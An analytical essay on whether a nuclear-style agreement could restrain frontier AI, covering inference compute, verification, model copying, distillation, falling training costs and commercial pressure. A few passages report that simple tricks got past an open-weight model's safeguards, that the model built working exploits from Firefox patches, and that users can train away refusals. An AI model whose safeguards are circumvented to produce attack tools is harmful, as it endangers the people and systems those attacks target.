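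Even a perfect count of training operations would measure only part of what an agreement is meant to limit. Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, and they often solve harder problems when allowed to write more. Developers can therefore make a model more capable without another training run by using more computation each time it runs.

Answering a question takes far less computation than training the model. Running a model takes roughly two operations per weight for each token it produces. A model with 400 billion weights therefore needs about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations for an answer of 1,000 tokens, and 8 × 10¹⁷ if it works through a million tokens first. The 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations used to train it would be enough for about 45 million of the longer answers. A laboratory could use a thousand times more computation on each of its hardest problems, and none of it would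 count toward a threshold on training.

States could extend the rule to cover large-scale use as well as training. Several of the six layers would work for both, and Shavit notes that chips could record the weights they hold while running a model. But inspectors would then be monitoring the computers that serve banks, hospitals and ministries, whose owners have their own secrets. This would bring back the problem Vaynman and Volpe identified, which a rule on training was supposed to avoid.

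Another option is to test the finished model and set limits on what it can do. This addresses the real concern more directly, but it requires good tests and access to the model, which is the developer's most valuable secret. Daley still defends monitoring training compute for now, because a big training run is visible and gives some warning before the model is finished. He regards compute as a temporary indicator that an agreement would have to revise.

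### Showing compliance without showing the secret

Vaynman and Volpe assume that inspectors who learn enough to judge an AI system will also learn how it works. This is true of a person reading source code, but it may not be true of a sealed computer that repeats part of a training run and reports only "pass" or "fail". Their pessimism is justified unless such a computer can withstand a government's best hackers. If it can, AI becomes more like nuclear technology, where close inspection is necessary but does limited harm.

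Nuclear inspectors managed something similar with the soft covers on warheads, but their task was easier because they only had to count the warheads, which they could do without seeing the design. AI inspectors have to check the weights and training data, which are also what the developer most wants to hide.

A monitoring system would need what Daley calls "filterability", meaning that the inspected state can confirm that the system reveals only whether the state is complying. He cites recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but notes that this falls well short of a whole system facing a hostile state. No method can prevent all leakage, and each government would still have to decide how much to accept.

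Rivals could learn more by working together to defeat prototype verification tools before they negotiate. Scientists from many countries did similar joint work on nuclear testing, spending two decades developing methods that went into the 1996 test ban treaty. AI researchers would need results much sooner, because the chips and training methods they were testing would be obsolete within a few years.

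## Copying and diffusion

Monitoring chips and data centres can reveal that someone is training a model, but it helps much less once the model exists, because a finished model, unlike a finished bomb, is a file that can be copied. Of all the differences between the two technologies, this one gives pessimists about coordination their best argument.

A model with a trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, fills one terabyte (8 × 10¹² bits) at one byte per parameter. A connection that carries one gigabit per second, which many households can buy, can transfer it in 8,000 seconds, a little over two hours. The top open-weight models are around 1 TB, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), would take about six hours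 at one byte per parameter. The sender keeps the original, and the copy works exactly as well.

A state cannot copy fissile material. To make enough for a second bomb, it has to run its reactor or centrifuges again, so even stealing every bomb secret leaves most of the work undone. In 1945, Soviet spies in the American bomb programme gave Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy, but Moscow could not test it until August 1949, largely because its engineers first had to find uranium, build a reactor and separate the plutonium.

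The basic knowledge needed to design a nuclear weapon has been public for decades. In the mid-1960s, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from published sources, and they produced a credible design in about three years. Sixty years later, only nine states have nuclear weapons. One reason is that building a bomb also requires fissile material, which is scarce. Another is that some states that could have built one, such as Japan and Germany, chose not to.

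### The Khan network

The best-known case of nuclear diffusion is that of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers home to Pakistan, which used them to build a bomb. From the late 1980s, Khan and a ring of middlemen sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

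Libya bought the fullest package, which included complete centrifuges, parts for many more and drawings of a warhead. It was still far from a bomb in October 2003, when Western governments diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts made in Malaysia. Libya gave up the programme that December, and the United States flew much of the equipment to Tennessee. Iran had more engineers and got further, but it took almost two decades after its first purchases to enrich uranium to reactor-fuel level.

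Khan's hardware moved slowly, in crates that a navy could stop, but the information he sold has been much harder to recover. Investigators found digital bomb designs on computers belonging to the Tinners, a Swiss family of engineers in the ring. The Swiss government destroyed the files, but officials later found another set of copies in the federal prosecutors' archive. Nobody knows who else has copies. However, a bomb design is useless without fissile material, while a stolen AI model needs only chips.

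### Open release and the lag behind the frontier

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives a copy to every state and company that wants one. It also gives up control for good. As AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains, the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and users can often train away its refusals. (AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute.)

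Developers who hold a model back may not gain much time. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected security teams access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could do this too. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but independent testers also found the model highly capable. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received them, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

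How far open-weight models trail closed ones depends on the test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time since a closed model first reached the same score on a broad index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. In cyber skills, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten in 2025. Epoch AI measured six to seven months in October 2026.

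Open models tend to lag further behind on tests that developers cannot see in advance. *How far behind are open models?* reports a lag of eight to ten months on private benchmarks and four to six on public ones. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. All these estimates compare only models that the public can use. Companies often have stronger models in-house, so the lag behind the best existing model is probably longer.

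By any of these measures, a limit on who may use an existing ability lasts months, unless it also binds the developers who release open weights. If the leaders stopped and the followers did not, the same figures suggest the followers would catch up in less than a year, though it might take longer if they depend on learning from the leaders' newest models.

### Theft and published research

A thief needs only one copy of a model's weights. Barnett points out that an ordinary training run spreads copies over many chips and saves further versions along the way. Weights can also leak when a developer shares them with a small group. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online for anyone to download.

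Published research spreads the ability to make new models. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in a 2017 paper that any rival could read. Companies have since become more secretive, but Barnett notes that frontier developers still publish methods for training efficiently across scattered sites, which are among the methods a cheater would need in order to hide from inspectors.

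### Distillation

Even if a company guards its weights perfectly, other developers can copy some of a model's ability if the company sells access to it. In distillation, a developer sends the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's ability with 3 percent of the training computation, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

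In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) alleges that the six companies extracted billions of tokens, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. The companies allegedly got around American restrictions by using resellers known as "transfer stations" and sharing premium subscriptions among teams. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and write that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

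The next day, a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, adds that the agencies published no evidence.

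Some details in the American account are certainly wrong. The agencies date one set of DeepSeek's extractions to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of the models DeepSeek used includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. These errors don't clear the companies, and the ministry's main defence was that the practice is normal. It is unclear how much of the Chinese companies' progress comes from distillation. But both governments agree that developers commonly train models on other models' answers, and that alone creates a problem for a restraint agreement.

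The agencies recommend that American companies look for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. These measures may slow distillation, but a company can't stop it completely while serving millions of customers, some of whom resell their access.

A distilled copy is often incomplete. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 did much worse than American models at cyberattacks, and suggests distillation as a possible reason. Distillation could explain the gap if the American models refused to answer dangerous questions, since a distiller would then have few such answers to learn from. Distillation also needs a stronger model to learn from, so it helps followers catch up much more than it helps them move ahead.

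### What falling compute does to a fixed threshold

A developer can also match an older model's ability by training a new model with much less compute. Epoch AI's best guess is that the training compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold each year, with an 80 percent chance that the rate is between twofold and 50-fold. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold. The highest comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. At that rate, the compute needed halves every two months.

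The range is wide because the data are poor. A researcher typically picks a level of ability, finds the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fits a line through them. Each level may have only a handful of models, and companies often keep their training compute secret. The 60-fold estimate also averages the levels using subjective weights. Epoch AI has doubts about its own figure because tenfold progress a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient to train than GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier and has a fairly similar design. Better training data, including data distilled from stronger models, probably account for much of the gain.

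Even so, the effect on thresholds is already visible. Wasil and colleagues put the most powerful models of 2024 at about 10²⁵ operations, so a limit set there would have looked like a freeze. But in January 2026, Moonshot had a model below that limit, Kimi K2.5, which took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations and scored 148 on Epoch AI's index of ability. GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models in November 2024, scored 129. The limit would therefore have allowed a 19-point improvement, more than twice the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Kimi K2.5 might have been less capable under the limit, because its developer could learn from research, and perhaps from other models' answers, that the limit would have prevented.

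Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations because models trained with that much compute are dangerous. The table shows how many H100 chips a developer would later need to train an equally capable model in 90 days, using the same assumptions about chip speed as before.

| Years after signing | Compute needed falls 2× a year | Falls 3× a year | Falls 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
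| 0 | 32,000 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 16,000 | 11,000 | 3,200 |
| 2 | 8,000 | 3,600 | 320 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 1,200 | 32 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 400 | 3 |

To keep the same ceiling on ability for four years, the parties would have to lower the threshold to about 6 × 10²⁴ operations at the slowest rate, 1.2 × 10²⁴ at the middle rate and 10²² at the fastest. If they left it at 10²⁶, a legal run after four years would be equivalent to one using 16, 81 or 10,000 times as much computing at the start. The number of chips needed to reach that ceiling would fall below the roughly 10,000 that satellites can reliably detect after about 20 months at the slowest rate, or six months at the fastest.

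An agreement might slow this decline. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large training runs far more than small ones. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older design, to transformers. In small experiments, the transformer's advantage grew from about sixfold at 10¹⁵ operations to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. If most gains depend on scale in this way, researchers who cannot run larger experiments will find fewer of them, and a small secret cluster will benefit less from the ones they find.

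This argument is promising, but the paper extrapolates a long way, from experiments that used at most 10¹⁸ operations to 10²³. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than scale. A negotiator could reasonably hope that a cap would slow the erosion but could not count on it.

Barnett therefore thinks any pause longer than a few months would need restrictions on AI research as well as on training. Inspectors might regularly interview leading researchers, since few people can advance the frontier and others might notice if they disappeared into a secret programme. Nuclear safeguards never required anything comparable, because inspectors could account for plutonium even while physicists published their research.

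### Undoing what has spread

States can reverse a nuclear build-up under inspection. In 1993, Russia agreed to sell the United States reactor fuel made from 500 tonnes of weapons uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads. Russian engineers diluted each kilogram of this uranium, which was about 90 percent uranium-235, with roughly 30 kilograms of uranium at 1.5 percent, producing a mixture at about 4.4 percent. American monitors visited the plants and measured the uranium flowing through the pipes. By the last delivery in 2013, the fuel had generated about a tenth of American electricity for many years.

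The monitors could confirm that Russia had diluted this uranium, but not that it had no more hidden elsewhere. Inspectors faced that harder task in South Africa, which had secretly built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991. After South Africa disclosed the programme two years later, the IAEA compared the enrichment plant's old operating records with the uranium in store, and eventually found the figures consistent. This was the usual material balance method, which works because uranium cannot be copied.

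Inspectors cannot draw up such a balance for a file, because making a copy uses up nothing and leaves the original unchanged. A developer could delete a model in front of inspectors and prove only that it had deleted that copy, so a government that honestly deleted every copy would have no way to convince its rival. Barnett considers verified deletion an unsolved problem. Even with tamper-proof logs of a training run, a developer could still read the weights from its own chips by measuring their physical signals, and would find this much easier than an outside thief would.

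Barnett works for MIRI, which favours an international halt. He rates both the development of a dangerous model and advances in training efficiency as almost impossible to reverse, but losing track of chips as only difficult to recover from. His reasoning on deletion does not depend on supporting a halt. It suggests that an agreement to prevent a dangerous model is much more likely to succeed than one to remove it, because once the model exists, inspectors would have to watch every computer that could run it.

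### What a copy does not supply

Copied weights are of little use without chips. A one-terabyte model needs at least 13 H100s just to hold it in memory, so in practice an owner would use two standard servers with eight chips each. These are easy to hide but support only a small operation.

Replacing a large workforce would take far more chips. Suppose the model uses a tenth of its trillion weights for each token, and each H100 runs at 10 percent of its peak speed, since chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train. Each chip then produces about 500 tokens a second, so a million copies working at once, each writing 50 tokens a second, would need 100,000 H100s. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Two countries with the same file could therefore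 get very different amounts of work out of it. Even countries with many chips are short of them, because demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than capacity (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

This protection weakens over time. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model at a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year. Some dangerous uses also need very few chips from the start, as the $1,000 Firefox attacks show. The need for chips is a much greater limit on a state that wants to automate its economy or army than on a criminal who wants one working exploit.

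A copied model also falls behind as developers train better ones. Whoever steals a model can adapt it, but making a substantially better one usually takes another large training run, which requires chips and electricity that inspectors can look for. Similarly, Iran relied for years on a centrifuge based on the 1970s design Khan had sold it, while Urenco moved on to far better machines. Diffusion therefore undermines limits on existing abilities more than limits on the frontier, and a cap on new training runs could still work even if copied models were widespread.

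Barnett warns that a model that can do AI research could be run to find more efficient training methods, without another large training run. Its owner might then need far less compute to train the next model, in which case a cap on large training runs would no longer be enough.

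## Commercial value and the cost of restraint

Commercial incentives, like copying and better algorithms, threaten a cap on new training runs. The companies that would have to obey the cap expect to earn a great deal from their next models, and their governments expect to benefit too. Nuclear weapons were much cheaper to give up because they never had paying customers.

### How the NPT left the profitable part alone

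Nuclear power provides about 9 percent of the world's electricity, from roughly 440 reactors in 31 countries, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global nuclear electricity generation reaches record high for second year running*. Its share was around 17 percent in the mid-1990s. Nuclear output has since reached a record, but the World Nuclear Association's *Review of nuclear energy* notes that total electricity demand grew faster.

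The NPT requires states without nuclear weapons to forgo them, but allows these states to have a civilian nuclear industry. Article IV recognises every member's "inalienable right" to produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as long as it keeps its promise not to spread or acquire weapons. Members also undertake to help one another with equipment, materials and know-how.

A country that gave up nuclear explosives under the Non-Proliferation Treaty lost no sales, because nobody had found a commercial use for them. Engineers had hoped to dig harbours and release natural gas with nuclear blasts, and Article V of the treaty promised members without weapons a share of the benefits. The United States carried out 27 such tests and the Soviet Union more than 100, but neither created a lasting business.

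Physical differences also kept nuclear power and nuclear weapons apart, though not completely. Most power reactors run on uranium far below weapons grade, so a country can operate one without holding weapons-grade uranium. The reactor produces plutonium, but the country must reprocess the spent fuel before it can use the plutonium in a bomb. The separation is therefore weakest at enrichment and reprocessing plants. Article IV mentions neither, and Iran has long insisted that its right to peaceful nuclear energy includes enrichment. But a country can run its reactors without either kind of plant if it buys its fuel abroad.

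AI has no equivalent of reactor-grade fuel. A model that repairs a customer's software can also search for vulnerabilities in a rival's, and its developer can use the same weights to work on designing the next model. Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer all use the same chips.

Negotiators could instead set the limit by capability, letting companies keep selling their existing models and forbidding only more capable ones. Like the NPT, this would spare existing business. But investors have paid largely for the business they expect in the future, which such a limit could restrict.

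### What AI earns and what its owners have promised to spend

AI developers' revenue is not yet much higher than the nuclear industry's, and may be lower. Baker very roughly puts nuclear power at 0.4 percent of gross world product, which is more than $400 billion a year. Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year at that rate.

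Revenue growth sets AI apart. A year earlier, Anthropic's quarterly revenue was $1.4 billion. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) takes these figures from the filing the company amended in November for its planned share sale. Quarter-over-quarter growth slowed to 47 percent in the third quarter, from 144 percent in the second, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million. It attributed the loss mainly to computing power bought on expensive short-term contracts.

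The same filing discloses about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The comparison overstates the burden if revenue keeps growing, but a company with such commitments has to count on that growth.

The large cloud companies are spending even faster. Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta came to over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. With SpaceX, which now owns xAI, the total could reach $828 billion, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). For comparison, the United States spends about $1 trillion a year on defence. Some of the companies' spending is on warehouses and ordinary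 computing, but AI accounts for most of the increase.

Training an individual model costs little compared with the four cloud companies' budget for this year. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that a frontier training programme costs hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 and projects $1 billion to $3 billion for late 2027. The companies' budget would cover about 240 programmes even at $3 billion each. A ban on the largest training runs would therefore leave most of their equipment available for paid work, provided there was still enough customer demand.

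### How money turns into resistance

Money already spent is less of an obstacle to an agreement than it seems. A chip bought last year costs the same with or without an agreement, and it can still serve customers under a cap. Future payments are a bigger obstacle, because companies committed to them expecting better models to bring in more revenue.

A leading developer also has to worry about falling prices. In its filing, Anthropic attributes a decrease of about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters to price reductions and discounts. If nobody could release a better model, followers would reach the cap within months and sell much the same product. Customers would benefit from the resulting price war, but the leader would lose the advantage its investors paid for.

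Those investors now include much of the public. A few technology companies make up an outsized share of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, so a cap that hurt them would also hurt pension savers. On 30 October 2026, companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in value. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes the fall partly to worry about AI spending. In the quarter, four of the five big spenders had spent more on equipment and other investments than their operations brought in. Some shareholders might therefore welcome a rule that let every company cut spending at the same time.

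Companies can turn their commercial interests into political pressure because a cap would impose losses on a few firms that know what they stand to lose, while any gain in safety would be spread over everyone. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict regulation of AI.

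Governments also have a financial stake in AI. They tax profits, salaries and gains on shares, and the US government has arranged to take 25 percent of the revenue from some chip sales to China. They also count on AI for growth. Under its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, China aims to have AI devices and software agents in use across more than 90 percent of its economy by 2030. On 29 September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed a White House accord committing them to safety controls and audits. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Gan notes that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed.

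### Does a large payoff rule out agreement?

Commercial revenue makes an agreement harder to keep only if earning it depends on breaking the cap, so a large industry is not necessarily an obstacle. In the repeated game, suppose existing products earn each side 10 per period whether both keep the agreement, one cheats or both race. All three payoffs rise by 10, so the differences between them stay the same and the agreement can still tolerate six periods of undetected cheating. If better models add 1 to the payoff from cheating and 1 to the payoff from racing, the tolerance falls to two periods.

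The commercial temptation to cheat on an AI agreement in secret is limited, because a company has to show a product to sell it. Rivals could buy access to a suspiciously capable model and test it. A cheater could still use the model internally, or pass it off as an improvement to an old one. But commercial incentives are probably a greater threat to an agreement before anyone signs it, or when a party considers leaving openly.

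Much of the commercial motive is also a wish to beat competitors, and companies can still do that under a rule that slows everyone equally. Gan models three AI companies moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months when they race and 69 months when they follow a common rule, chosen to serve their joint interest, on how much compute goes to research. Under the rule, the companies get there at the same time, so none has a worse chance of winning the market than if they had raced.

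Gan attributes the haste to competition for the market and to the fact that each company bears only part of the danger it creates. He then removes these causes one at a time. If racing carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, removing competition first closes over 90 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Competition accounts for less of the gap if the other cause is removed first, and its average share over the two orders is 65 percent. If racing carries a 25 percent risk, that average is 44 percent.

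These percentages are not measurements, because Gan sets the strength of the contest so that racing companies choose to spend half their compute on research. Any other reason for haste would therefore count as commercial rivalry. The more robust result is that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its competitors slow down only partly.

In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons, which were used profitably in refrigerators and spray cans but were destroying the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest producer, came to support the limits, partly because it expected to sell the substitutes. This precedent may not carry over to AI, because the nearest substitute for a forbidden model is one already on sale, and it is unclear whether customers would be content with it.

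Working hours are the less hopeful precedent. Dasdan models firms that would all do better if they used higher productivity to shorten hours, because their market shares stay the same if they all expand. But when each firm gains by expanding alone, none holds back. European governments have shortened hours by law, but Dasdan considers the result partial, costly and under constant competitive pressure. He offers this as an interpretation rather than a proof.

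### The cost of stopping at today's models

The economic cost of a frontier cap is the difference between what AI would have produced with better models and what it produces without them. No published study appears to have estimated this for a cap that leaves existing models on sale. Charlie_Guthmann (2026) asked for such an estimate in a September forum post, *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, and reported having seen no great analysis. According to the post, companies could still adapt models to particular tasks, improve the software around them, run them more cheaply and reorganise to use them under a cap.

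*Financial costs of an AI pause* (2026), by a private investor, considers a scenario in which an international agency restricts AI development for two years from the start of 2028, cutting spending on training by 90 percent and slowing progress fivefold. AI revenue falls only 2 percent in the first year, from $930 billion to $911 billion, and then grows by a third in the second. Without the pause, it would have reached $1.52 trillion in the first year and $2.43 trillion in the second. The industry survives, and nearly all of its loss is forgone growth.

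Share prices fall much harder than revenue, because they reflect expected profits many years ahead.

| Sector | Immediate change | Change after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI companies | −69% | −64% |
| Chip companies | −56% | −50% |
| AI applications | −44% | −34% |
| Large cloud companies | −34% | −24% |
| Rest of the S&P 500 | −12% | −1% |

In the model, the S&P 500 as a whole drops 27.8 percent at first. It still drops 22.2 percent if only a quarter of AI's near-term value depends on new training runs, instead of half, so other assumptions account for much of the fall. One is that the economy would be growing 30 percent a year by 2040 without a pause. Another is that regulation would halve the pace of AI progress after the pause ends, which is presumably why a four-year pause costs shareholders only about 2 percentage points more than a one-year pause. The estimate is more useful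 for showing who would object to a cap than for estimating what a cap would cost.

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report from the research institute RAND, compares two imagined economies up to 2045. In one, AI remains a tool that assists people. In the other, AI agents can replace workers and researchers and make copies of themselves. The second economy grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average, although the median difference over 1,000 simulations is 2.6 points. Sytsma presents the result as an upper bound because he assumes that the agents are safe and are introduced smoothly.

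A permanent ban on agents is a much harsher rule than a cap on the next model, since today's models already work as agents. Sytsma's estimate of the gain from having agents that can replicate themselves one year earlier is closer to the cost of a temporary pause. He adds up the extra output, discounted at 8 percent a year, and finds a median gain of about 60 percent of one year's GDP. That is 5 percent of annual GDP for each month, which for the United States would be about $1.4 trillion. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is 20 to 380 percent of GDP for the whole year.

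Economists disagree even more about how much growth AI will bring. Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, found forecasts that AI will add from 0.1 to 30 percentage points to annual growth over the next decade. At the bottom of that range, a cap would sacrifice almost no growth. It is also unclear how much growth depends on new models. In an exchange under the forum post *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, one side holds that stopping AI would shut off nearly all growth. The other expects growth above 5 percent a year even with AI frozen at its 2027 level, because companies would still be adapting existing models to robots and other uses.

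Restraint can be worth a high cost. Sytsma calculates that the safety and other benefits of keeping AI a tool would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual GDP to make up for the lost output, and calls this threshold relatively modest compared with the possible harm. *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year to reduce that risk is justified in most of the cases he considers. Stanford GSB (2026) reports that the best level of spending averaged slightly more than 8 percent of GDP across 10 million simulations, though it was zero in about a third of them. Jones studied spending on safety rather than a cap, but both give up output to reduce the same danger.

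### Access as a reward for compliance

Commercial value also gives negotiators something to offer. In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed in his "Atoms for Peace" speech that countries share nuclear technology for peaceful purposes under international supervision. The IAEA followed in 1957, and the United States supplied research reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries that promised to use them peacefully. Commercial rivalry did not prevent agreement. Washington and Moscow competed to sell nuclear power to developing countries while they negotiated arms control, as AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* points out.

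*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an AI version of Atoms for Peace, in which member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with states that would otherwise miss out, and keep non-members from undercutting them. The benefits might be cheap access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing power or cash. A state that broke the rules could lose access to advanced chips and models. O'Keefe thinks this threat is credible because the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain.

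Under the "Secure Chips Agreement" proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its AI regulation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a plan in which certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. The Montreal Protocol similarly restricted trade with non-members, and it later paid poorer members to replace ozone-depleting chemicals.

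An offer of better access to chips depends on the government continuing to honour it. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the worldwide chip rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 sorted countries into three groups, with almost no limits for close allies and no chips for countries under an arms embargo. A country in the middle group that changed its policies to get better access would have lost that opportunity within months, when the next administration abandoned the rule.

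Sceptics object that such benefits spread the capability the agreement is meant to limit. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor for peaceful use, and the United States had supplied its heavy water. India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group and tightening their export rules. Most countries that received reactors never built a bomb, but just one reactor helped India become a nuclear-armed state.

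O'Keefe accepts the point and warns that a state could take its share of chips and model weights, then leave the agreement and keep both. This risk is more serious for some benefits than for others. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish between sharing resources, access and profits, which differ in what a defector could keep.

| Benefit | What it adds to the recipient's capability | What the giver can take back |
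|---|---|---|
| Chips on the recipient's soil | Power to train and run models | Only future deliveries |
| Model weights | The whole model | Nothing |
| Use of a model over the internet | Its answers, which can help to train a copy | Access, at any time |
| A share of profits | Money, which may buy chips | Only future payments |

Internet access and money are therefore safer offers than chips or model weights. They may also be less attractive, since a country that depends on a foreign company's servers can lose the service in a political dispute. As a compromise for the Gulf states, CNAS (2025) recommends secure data centres on their territory, with safeguards to keep these states from overtaking the US in compute. This compromise protects the American position rather than rewarding restraint.

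Offers of access also have more influence over countries that are behind than over the two that lead. China has its own models, is building its own chip industry, and can retaliate by withholding rare earths, which Western makers of magnets and motors need. In May 2026, Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. The buyers had to certify that they would not use the chips for military purposes. When Trump and Xi's summit ended that week, no chips had shipped and neither side had signed anything on AI.

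The terms of the sale did not require China to limit its training. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so 75,000 of them could complete roughly 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. A single buyer could exceed a threshold of 10²⁶ operations while keeping its promise about military use.

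## Who can build it: states, companies and their number

An agreement has to cover everyone who could do what it forbids. For nuclear weapons that has meant states, but for frontier AI it mostly means private companies, nearly all of them in two countries.

### Why only nine states have nuclear weapons

Governments have owned or directed every nuclear weapons programme so far. In the United States, private firms did much of the work, but under government contract. DuPont, for example, built the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State. In 1946, Congress made the country's fissile material government property and kept it that way until 1964. Diplomats negotiating over warheads could therefore assume that the other side's government controlled its country's arsenal.

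In the early 1960s, American leaders worried that too many governments would soon have nuclear weapons. In March 1963, President Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that, without a test ban, there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). He thought a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25. A new nuclear power would not have to match the superpowers. Kennedy estimated that 10 or 15 tests could give it a weapon two or three times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

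In 1970 there were six nuclear-armed states, counting Israel, which has never confirmed having the bomb. Today there are only nine. The low number does not show that Kennedy was wrong to worry, because he was arguing for a treaty rather than making a firm prediction, and he got a partial test ban in August 1963.

Cost kept some countries from building nuclear weapons, but it can't be the main reason so few have built them. The American wartime programme cost about $2 billion, roughly $30 billion in today's money. Sweden gave up a serious programme in the 1960s, partly because its armed forces preferred to spend the money on conventional weapons. But Pakistan and North Korea built bombs, while the far richer West Germany and Japan did not.

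Alliances probably explain more of the restraint among rich countries. The United States promised to defend West Germany, Japan and South Korea, which gave them less need for a bomb of their own. It could also threaten to withdraw that protection. In the mid-1970s, it warned South Korea that the two countries' whole security relationship was at risk, and South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French reprocessing plant. In 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected with evidence of secret work, the United States made Taiwan shut down a research reactor. Israel used force instead, bombing an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

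The NPT's effect is harder to judge, because most of the states that signed it had no strong wish for a bomb. The treaty did make it easier for a state to prove to a nervous neighbour that it wasn't building one. Argentina and Brazil, which were suspicious of each other's nuclear programmes, set up joint inspections in 1991 and joined the NPT later that decade.

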